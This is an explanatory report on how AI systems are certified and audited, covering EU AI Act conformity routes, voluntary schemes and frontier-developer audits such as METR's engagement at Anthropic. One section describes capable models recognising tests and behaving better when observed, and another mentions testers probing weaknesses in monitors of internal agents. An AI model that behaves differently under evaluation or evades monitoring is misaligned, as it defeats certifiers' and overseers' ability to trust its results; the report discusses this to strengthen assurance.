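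The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes technical standards, runs a scheme called CertifAIEd, whose criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor trained and authorised by IEEE examines the product against the relevant criteria, and IEEE reviews the assessment before granting the mark. CertifAIEd is closer to the interests of job applicants than AIUC-1, which AIUC designed mainly for companies that buy agents. But assessors can disagree more about whether an explanation is transparent enough than about the number of unauthorised refunds, so the CertifAIEd mark depends more on who does the assessment.

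India has a government standard that covers only fairness, TEC 57050, published in 2023 by the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, part of the Department of Telecommunications. Agarwal, who works for the department, and Nene describe it as a framework for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems that includes certification. The assessor first judges the risk of bias, then chooses measures and thresholds, and then tests the system. Developers can rate their own systems or bring in an outside auditor, so a buyer who sees a TEC rating should ask who produced it. The Singapore government's AI Verify toolkit, released in 2022, helps companies test their own systems and report the results, but it does not certify them.

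AIUC-1 and UL 3115 both schedule checks on fixed dates. Fixed dates are easy to enforce, but the risk may change between checks.

### Measuring the wrong thing

A ranking tool can pass an excellent test and still be bad at finding nurses. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's outputs, such as benchmark scores and refusal rates, from its outcomes, the effects on people once somebody uses it. Most tests measure outputs. The name swap, for instance, shows whether changing the names changes the ranking, but not whether the nurses at the top of the list are better at the job than those further down, or whether recruiters look past the first page.

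Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to rest on independently verified outcomes, including evidence that the system does some good. For the ranking tool, a certifier could compare hospitals that use it with similar hospitals that don't, and count how many of the nurses they hired were still in their jobs a year later. This would be far more informative than a name swap, but it would take well over a year, and by then the vendor would have replaced the version in the study. Outcome evidence is therefore better used to check the test than required for every certificate. If high scores on the quick test were associated with better hiring in the slow study, the certifier would have grounds to keep using the quick test on later versions.

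A group at Carnegie Mellon University has tried to widen the examination in another direction. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built a framework that covers both the way an organisation develops a system and the results it gets. It has four parts:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life
- interview questions for each group, from managers and developers to users and the people the system affects
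- a rubric for grading the work and its results against good practice
- a template for the final report, modelled on assurance reports in accounting

An assessor using it on the ranking tool would ask recruiters how they use the list, and might learn that they never open an application ranked below fiftieth, which no test of the software would have revealed.

The researchers tried the framework on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report that the framework worked in both organisations and uncovered problems specific to each system, and that assessors need to be flexible and time their assessments well.

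These results are encouraging but early. The framework's designers ran both trials themselves, so it is unclear whether other assessors using the same questions would find the same problems. Kim and colleagues do not claim to have shown that better development causes better results. They count anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system as a third party. ISO's definition is stricter and would still treat a company's own audit department as a first party.

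### The next version

Suppose the hospital's certificate covers version 4.2, and a month later the vendor replaces it with 4.3. Strictly speaking, the hospital now uses an uncertified product. Vendors would give up on certification if every small fix required a new examination, but even a small one can have large effects. For example, adding one sentence to a language model's instructions may alter thousands of rankings.

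In its submission, AIUC proposes that institutions agree in advance on which changes count as material. Its list includes a new model or model version, new instructions, data sources or tools, wider permissions, weaker human oversight, a new group of customers, and a serious incident or near miss. A material change should lead to a new assessment of the affected parts, and to a full assessment only if nobody can show that the rest is unaffected. European law has its own rule for such cases, called "substantial modification".

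This arrangement is sensible, but the vendor usually decides whether a change is material. Quarterly tests limit the risk, although a vendor with monthly releases would still put two untested versions into use between tests. Where a computer can score the answers, the certifier could rerun several thousand secret cases on every release at little cost. The certifier has to keep replacing these cases because the vendor learns something from each pass or fail.

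The tool can also get worse while its software stays the same. Nursing schools may rename their diplomas, or applicants may begin to write their CVs with AI, so that applications no longer resemble those in the test. Only monitoring in use will catch this. Each month, the hospital could draw 300 recent applications at random and repeat the name swap on them. If none failed, this would give a new upper bound of 1%. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that aviation requires incident reports and medicine monitors drugs for side effects after they go on sale. Where AI has no similar reporting duty, a certifier may never learn that a tool it certified has gone wrong elsewhere.

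### Parts from several suppliers

The ranking tool's CV reader might come from one company and its language model from another. Suppose the CV reader drops any table it cannot parse, and many foreign nurses list their diplomas in a table. The language model then receives applications with no qualifications and correctly ranks them low. Each company's part could pass its own tests, and these nurses would still miss out on interviews.

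*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) compares this problem with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to deal with the resulting errors. In aerospace, audits of how parts work together normally use outside auditors, follow a written standard, and test the whole system when a fault would affect all of it.

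Davis and colleagues looked for similar audits in AI. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that treated the connections between a system's parts, or between a system and its surroundings, as central to the audit. Nearly two thirds of the 58 proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. Seven dealt with hiring. They conclude that these audits fall well short of what other industries expect of an audit, and that auditors' access to information largely determines what they can examine. They searched in November 2024 and left out ISO and IEEE standards, so the review misses AIUC-1 and understates the activity since. They also counted only publications, so they may have missed careful work that certifiers did not publish. Even so, they found few tested methods that a certifier could simply adopt.

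One approach is to test the assembled product, as AIUC recommends for financial institutions. This would have caught the missing diplomas if the test had included CVs with tables. But the vendor would still depend on its suppliers. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology startup, lost access to Anthropic's Claude model without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. A vendor in that position would have to switch models quickly, and its certificate would then describe a product that no longer exists. Contracts can reduce this risk if they require suppliers to announce changes and allow audits, but a small vendor may have little chance of getting such terms from a large AI company.

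### Models that recognise a test

Every calculation so far assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that the most capable models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. They add that METR, which evaluates advanced AI, no longer considers pre-release capability tests sufficient on their own. If a model behaves better when tested, 3,000 clean tests support "below 0.1%" only for cases that the model takes to be tests.

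A system that detects when it is being tested can mislead a certifier, as has already happened with cars. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test and run their full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by attaching measuring equipment to the cars and driving them in ordinary traffic.

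Certifiers can build test cases from real applications, with the spelling mistakes and odd formatting left in, and mix them into the AI tool's normal work. If the tool fails on 1 in 3,000 cases in the laboratory but on 30 in 3,000 cases of the same kind in use, something is wrong with the laboratory test, whatever the cause. For agents, AIUC recommends examining records of what the agent did, including the tools it used and the results, because the reasoning a model displays may not reflect the steps it took.

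Hidden tests work for routine tasks such as ranking applications or answering customers. They are less useful for dangerous requests that rarely occur in normal traffic and that nobody should stage in a live system. For those requests, a certifier can rely more on limits outside the model. If the payment system rejects every refund above €100 that a manager hasn't approved, testers can check that rule directly, and it holds even if the model behaves differently when observed.

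## When does EU law require an outside certifier?

The certificates described so far are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires a conformity assessment for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. But for most kinds of high-risk system, including the tool that ranks job applicants, the vendor does the whole assessment without an outside certifier.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that already needs an outside assessment under the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act, such as the law on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. Or it may serve one of the purposes in Annex III, whose eight points include biometrics (point 1), hiring (point 4), and courts and elections (point 8).

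Article 43 sets the procedure for each group. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended this article in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act as it now stands. Whoever does the assessment must check the same requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Like ISO/IEC 42001, these requirements do not specify an error rate.

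### The hiring tool

For points 2 to 8 of Annex III, vendors follow a procedure called internal control, set out in Annex VI. The vendor checks that its quality management system meets the Act's rules and uses its technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation. ISO calls this a first-party assessment.

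The vendor then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. It must keep the declaration for ten years. It receives no certificate, because nobody outside the company has examined the tool. The same procedure applies to software that helps officials examine asylum applications or helps judges interpret the law.

Under internal control, a vendor must still prepare technical documentation. This must state how accurate the tool is for the specific groups of people on whom customers will use it, and include test reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed. A vendor that sells to hospitals would therefore have to document how well its tool handles nurses, including those with foreign diplomas if it describes the applicants accurately. Authorities can ask to see this documentation, but the hospital normally gets only the instructions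 for use.

### A face-recognition system

The retail chain might also want cameras that compare shoppers' faces with photographs of people it has banned. Data protection law may well forbid this, but if the chain found a lawful way, the system would fall under point 1 of Annex III. Only for that point can the Act require a notified body, which is a certifier that an EU member state has designated for the task.

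Under Annex VII, the notified body examines both the developer's quality management system and the technical documentation of the particular AI system. Voluntary schemes often sell these two examinations separately. The notified body gets full access to the developer's training and testing data where it needs it. If the developer's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests of its own. It can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only with a reasoned request and after other reasonable means have failed.

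If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. It then audits the quality management system periodically and may test the product again during these audits.

The developer can choose internal control instead, like the vendor of the hiring tool, if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. These are European standards, and a developer that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. If the developer takes the Annex VII route and its customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

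The Omnibus made the European Commission's AI Office responsible for any outside assessment that Article 43 requires of a high-risk system if the company builds the system on its own general-purpose model or makes it part of a very large online platform. The Commission delegates the assessment to a notified body, which the company pays directly. This does not apply to regulated products such as medical devices.

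### A medical device

The hospital wants software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. If medical-device law requires a notified body to assess this software, the manufacturer follows that law's procedure, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment. It has the same access to data and the same power to run its own tests as under Annex VII. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, stresses that the Omnibus left this integrated procedure in place.

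Adding AI to a product does not by itself require an outside assessor. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. The AI Act's amended Article 43 keeps that option if the manufacturer has also applied standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. For machinery, legislators moved AI safety out of this procedure and into machinery law, to which the Commission must add matching requirements by August 2028.

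Some systems belong to both groups. Software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first is in point 5 of Annex III, so on that basis alone its maker could assess it internally. If the software is also high-risk as a medical device, the device procedure takes precedence.

| | Ranking tool | Face recognition in shops | Stroke-detection software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the Act | Annex III, point 4 | Annex III, point 1 | Annex I, medical devices |
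| Who assesses it | The vendor | A notified body, or the developer if it has fully applied harmonised standards | A notified body, where device law requires one |
| Longest validity of an outside certificate | No certificate | Four years | Five years |
| High-risk rules apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A buyer can tell from the CE marking whether a notified body took part, because the body's identification number follows the mark if it did. A hiring tool would carry the mark without a number, which means only that the vendor has declared its own product compliant.

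### How standards decide the route

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. A developer that follows one is presumed to comply only with the requirements the standard covers, and only once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, for *European AI Standards*, and describe these standards as central to efficient compliance. Without them, a small company has to work out for itself what the Act's general wording requires.

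Standards make compliance easier to show for the hiring tool but do not affect who assesses it. For face recognition, they can determine whether the developer needs an outside assessor. The developer must use a notified body if no harmonised standards exist and the Commission has issued no specifications of its own. The developer must also use one if it has applied a standard only in part or has not applied existing specifications. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the notified body assesses the restricted part.

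Once standards arrive, they will therefore reduce compulsory outside checking. This makes some sense, because a detailed standard leaves the developer less room to interpret the law in its own favour. But under internal control, the developer decides whether it has applied the standard in full, and no notified body reviews that decision before the cameras go on sale.

The standards are late. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 they agreed on exceptional measures, including a small drafting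 group to finish six of the most delayed texts. They aimed to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that it had published EN 18286, a standard for quality management systems at companies that provide AI systems. A standard creates the presumption of conformity only once the European Commission cites it, and the Commission first checks whether the standard reflects the Act, as its *General FAQ* explains. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the citation for EN 18286 appeared on 14 October 2026. The other standards were still in development that month.

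EN 18286 covers how a company manages its work but not the requirements on data, human oversight or accuracy, so it could not by itself exempt a face-recognition developer from using a notified body. If the high-risk rules applied today, that developer would have to use one. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not change this, because the Commission has not cited that standard for the AI Act.

The Commission can write "common specifications", which have the same legal effect as the standards, if the remaining standards are still delayed or if the standards bodies deliver texts that do not adequately address fundamental rights. In either case, it may act only if it does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period.

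The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards organisations draft AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026). This matters for certification because these organisations are private bodies whose standards will help determine which developers can do without an outside assessor.

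### When a new version needs a new assessment

A notified body's certificate lasts for at most four years for systems in Annex III and five years for those under Annex I. The notified body can extend it for further periods of the same length after a reassessment. It must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the developer does not fix the problem in time.

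When a developer changes a system, the Act requires a new conformity assessment if the change is a "substantial modification", whichever assessment route the developer used before. A change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee or plan for it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Applied to the ranking tool, the definition gives some clear answers:

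- The vendor corrects a spelling mistake on the results page. This is not a substantial modification.
- The vendor assessed the tool for shop work and now offers it to hospitals for nursing posts. The intended purpose has changed, so it needs a new assessment.
- The tool keeps learning from recruiters' choices, within limits that the vendor set and documented at the start. These changes do not count.

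Many cases lie in between. After a small change to the language model's instructions, for example, the vendor would have to test the tool again to find out whether it still meets the requirements. AIUC's list of material changes is easier to apply than the Act's definition, but the definition can cover changes that nobody thought to list.

The route also determines who decides whether a change requires a new assessment. Under Annex VII, the developer must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether to require a new assessment or add a supplement to the existing certificate. Under internal control, the developer decides alone. It could also describe its planned changes so broadly at the start that hardly any later release would count as unplanned, and no outsider would see that description unless an authority asked for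 it.

If a vendor puts its ranking tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once the tool's design changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A vendor that sells only to private companies and makes no significant design changes could stay outside the rules indefinitely, although few AI products remain unchanged for long.

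### Too few notified bodies

The rules for designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but countries have been slow to use them. There seems to be no official count of the bodies designated under the AI Act, and the number is probably very small. Team-NB says designation can begin only after the EU and national governments have adopted implementing rules, which it thought might happen in early 2027.

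The delay was one reason for the Omnibus. The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems in August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission first proposed to tie the new dates to the arrival of standards and other support. The rules would have applied to Annex III systems six months after the Commission confirmed that this support was available, and to products twelve months after, with final deadlines in case the support never came. The legislators adopted only the final deadlines, 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products. Companies can now plan around fixed dates, but the rules will apply then even if standards and notified bodies are not ready.

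The Omnibus is also meant to speed up designation. A certifier that wants approval under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and undergo one assessment, if the product law has such a procedure. Notified bodies already designated under a product law can use this procedure too. A body designated under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act.

Each designation covers only certain kinds of system, which are identified by a new list of codes. A body that wants to assess the stroke software would need the code for medical devices, and there is another code for AI that processes images. Other codes cover generative AI and, under "emerging" technologies, AI agents. The only Annex III systems with codes are biometric ones. Hiring tools have no code because notified bodies have no role in assessing them.

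Until the new designations are made, notified bodies that work under product law may assess AI in those products if their existing approval included checks of their independence, internal organisation and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Article 43 sets that date only as an application deadline, but the explanatory part of the Omnibus describes their power to assess AI as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. If the power does end then, it will end six months before the rules for medical devices take effect.

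Team-NB complains that the extra year is too short, because governments let almost two years pass without setting up designation procedures. If designation starts in early 2027, there will be about a year and a half to approve the notified bodies and then assess every device that needs it. The association expects bottlenecks and differences between countries, and a "failed implementation" for medical devices if nothing changes. It says late standards will also complicate the assessments.

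Team-NB represents organisations that would benefit from easier designation, so it has an interest in this forecast. But the legislators also cited the slow creation of national assessment systems as a reason for the postponement, and Niestadt reports that companies and others raised the same problem in the Commission's consultations. The exemption for products already on the market should shorten the queue somewhat, but it will not help a manufacturer with a new device in autumn 2028 or a hospital waiting for it. The Commission has also promised guidelines on designating assessment bodies, according to a document on IPEX, a document-sharing platform for EU institutions and national parliaments.

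### Should makers assess themselves?

The shortage of notified bodies is a strong practical argument for internal control. If every hiring tool, exam-marking program and credit-scoring system needed an outside certificate by December 2027, many could not get one in time, however good they were. According to the AI Act's preamble, legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had most of their experience in product safety.

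Cost is another argument. The Commission estimated that complying with the Act would cost a company at most €10,000, but Niestadt notes that it later accepted that several of its estimates could be too low. The Commission expected that postponing the high-risk rules would by itself save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. An outside assessment would add fees and waiting time, which would be hardest on a small vendor with one product.

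Makers also know their systems better than anyone else, and a notified body would need weeks to learn a fraction of what they know. Because makers sign the declaration themselves, they cannot tell an authority that they merely relied on an examiner's judgement.

However, the vendor's knowledge helps applicants only if the vendor acts on it. Its engineers may know that the tool marks down foreign nursing diplomas and still find reasons to call the error acceptable, because their employer loses sales if they don't. The CE marking also doesn't help the hospital tell a careful vendor from a careless one, since both sign the same declaration.

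The vendor also makes an earlier and more important decision, which is whether its tool is high-risk at all. Even if the tool is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, the vendor can conclude that it poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, objected to leaving this classification entirely to the vendor. The Commission had proposed that vendors that exempt themselves should no longer have to register their systems, which consumer and civil society groups opposed. The legislators kept registration but shortened the form. Outsiders can therefore still find out that a vendor has exempted itself, and authorities can ask for its reasons.

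For systems whose errors are hard for their victims to see, the case for an outside examination before sale is stronger than the Act's present division suggests. Defenders of internal control can answer that authorities check products after sale and can order a vendor to correct or withdraw them. This works for a kettle that catches fire, because the owner notices. But rejected job applicants can seldom tell whether a hiring tool made an error, and without complaints an inspector has little reason to pick one tool out of thousands. Delays in appointing the national authorities weaken this safeguard further.

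The Commission can change that division without a new law. Article 43 allows it to extend the Annex VII procedure, or parts of it, to systems in points 2 to 8. For example, it could require notified bodies to examine the test results of hiring tools and leave the quality management system to the vendor. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The capacity condition could keep delaying an extension. As long as no vendor of hiring tools needs a notified body, certifiers have little reason to train people to assess such tools, and the resulting lack of assessors remains an argument against requiring outside assessment.

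## How are the developers of the most capable models audited?

The vendor of the ranking tool did not build the language model inside it. Neither the vendor nor its certifier can see how the model's developer trained it, which faults the developer knows about, or how well it guards the model against theft. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that an audit of a company that builds on such a model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system.

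One proposal is for a new kind of audit that would draw on information the developer does not publish. The auditor would check whether the developer's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal covers developers whose models are at most a year behind the best, and concentrates on models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are kept secret. Several of the proposal's 48 contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, AIUC and UL Solutions, and so have an interest in more AI assessment.

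### Why auditors look at the whole company

An auditor who tests only a developer's public chatbot and finds nothing seriously wrong may be right about the chatbot but still give a false picture of the developer. The company probably runs other models too, such as unfinished ones that only its researchers use, special versions for large customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the chatbot. Brundage and colleagues call this problem portfolio blindness. It is one form of what they call an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from a part.

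The auditor's results, like those for the ranking tool, may stop applying when engineers loosen a filter, connect a new tool or send some users to a cheaper model. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as with the CV reader that dropped the nurses' diplomas. Even the best safeguards on the public chatbot offer little protection if a thief can copy the weights from a poorly guarded server and run the model without them. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

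They therefore want auditors to examine the models and surrounding software, the computing hardware, and the way the company makes decisions. Hardware matters because training a large model takes enormous computing power, so a company that can't explain where its computing time went may have trained a model it did not mention. Interviews and records of past decisions help the auditor judge how far to trust the company's documents, for instance by showing whether the author of a safety report was under pressure to approve a launch.

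The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour; theft of models or data, or tampering with them; and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. It leaves out slow changes to society, such as the loss of skills that people no longer practise, because auditors can't easily trace these to one company's decisions.

A company-wide audit covers so much that auditors may examine nothing closely, and it could become a review of policies and organisation charts. A certificate for a management system has much the same weakness. The proposal guards against this by including tests of the AI at every level of audit. From the second level up, auditors also rerun a sample of the company's own tests to see whether they get the same results.

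### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust. The researchers call the cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, in several versions and with some safeguards switched off, plus a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
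| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, records of computing use and past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in whatever they did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, and major decisions as the company makes them | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
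| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The largest step is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor looks for mistakes and carelessness and assumes the company is not trying to deceive anyone. A developer that cheated as Volkswagen did in its emissions tests could well pass at either level. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant for cases where neither side trusts the other, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

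The levels describe how thoroughly the auditors investigated and what they assumed, rather than a probability. Auditors can use the rule of three to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, but nobody can calculate such a figure for a company's safety culture. At AAL-1, the auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could also conclude, after checking the records, that the company followed its own release procedure.

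Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

Researchers who surveyed the field in December 2025 found that most outside evaluators had only the access that any customer could buy. Evaluations covered a single point in time, were done under confidential contracts, and seldom looked at how companies made decisions. The researchers counted a review by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, among the first AAL-1 audits. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. However, METR had earlier stated in *Clarifying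 METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything.

Access has since improved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering the AI agents they use internally. Testers also spent three weeks at Anthropic and later three weeks at OpenAI looking for ways around the systems that monitor those agents, and found new weaknesses at both. By autumn the best engagements had some features of AAL-2, such as long visits and staff interviews, but they were still far from AAL-3, under which the auditor could examine anything.

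### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

One of the most detailed of these engagements concerned how much AI companies speed up their research by using their own models to develop the next ones. No test of a released model could answer this question. If the speedup is large, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them, and the public might learn of them only months later.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on an AI news site, reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. That is roughly 137 working days in total, about ten times the audit time under ISO/IEC 42006 for the vendor of the ranking tool. METR held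 about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no fee but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

METR's evaluators saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using each one. These dates matter because a model may help to build its successor long before it is released, or even if it is never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

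Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task is one with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The main numerical evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying each estimate by twelve gives the number of months of progress at the old rate that the company would now make in a year:

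| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise | About 24; 16 to 36 |

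The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects only the error in each model's score. The other ranges also reflect choices such as what to assume about task difficulty, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A value at the low end, 1.1, would mean that hardly anything has changed. METR's overall figure is therefore a judgement that also draws on interviews and internal measures.

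METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, again with much uncertainty. By that estimate, if the overall speed is twice the old rate, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Employees who answered informal polls thought AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Both the twofold overall speedup and the twelvefold individual one can be right, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

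The evaluators also reviewed Anthropic's public claim, in its August risk report, that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and the company added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

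In ISO's terms, the larger assessment was an evaluation, while the review of the risk report was closer to an audit. The review shows what reviewers can learn from access to private documents. The public sentence was arguably accurate, but no outsider could have known how close it came to being inaccurate.

### Weighing evidence that readers cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and used it to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said this information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR wrote that the public must now rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

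Redactions can prevent readers from checking a report, and undisclosed redactions can also mislead them. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss. These measures protect readers from being misled. METR formed its view before Anthropic removed anything, so the redactions did not distort its conclusion.

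A refusal of access is more serious, because it limits what the evaluators know. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and the development of new capabilities. METR had reached no conclusion on it, so the report verified nothing about that division. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, so readers can't infer that the answer was embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have the auditor draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors may.

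METR's record gives some reason to trust its judgement. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that an earlier Anthropic report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the staff survey behind it. It also disclosed that one member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. However, METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

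It isn't obvious that Anthropic would have preferred a lower number, because faster research is worrying for safety but may also attract investors and recruits. There is therefore less reason to give this finding the extra weight that people often give to findings that go against the interests of whoever supplied the evidence.

Anthropic's progress on measurable tasks has probably sped up, but the size of the speedup is much less certain. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but a range of 1.3 to 3 times is a better summary than "twice". The estimate is also weak evidence about open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

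It would help if a second group with no ties to METR read the unredacted version and reported whether it reached the same conclusion. More reports from METR would do little to replace the missing evidence. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the full report and could inspect the audit itself. This would keep trade secrets from competitors while giving the public two judgements to compare.

The difficulty also depends on the subject. In the four-company pilot earlier that year, METR stated that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. A company can often describe a weakness in its monitoring after fixing it. But evidence of how a company made its research faster is close to instructions for doing the same, so disputes over redaction are likely to be worst on this subject.

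### A voluntary accord and a state law

METR could do this work because Anthropic invited it. On 29 September 2026, six companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on what the White House calls "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits, and reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the meeting.

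The accord calls for outside auditors but does not say who qualifies as one. Anthropic describes the pledge as a promise to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators", and including "evaluators" makes the pledge easier to keep. A developer could hire a firm to run one set of benchmarks on one model and say it had worked with an outside evaluator, even though such testing is much narrower than an audit of the company.

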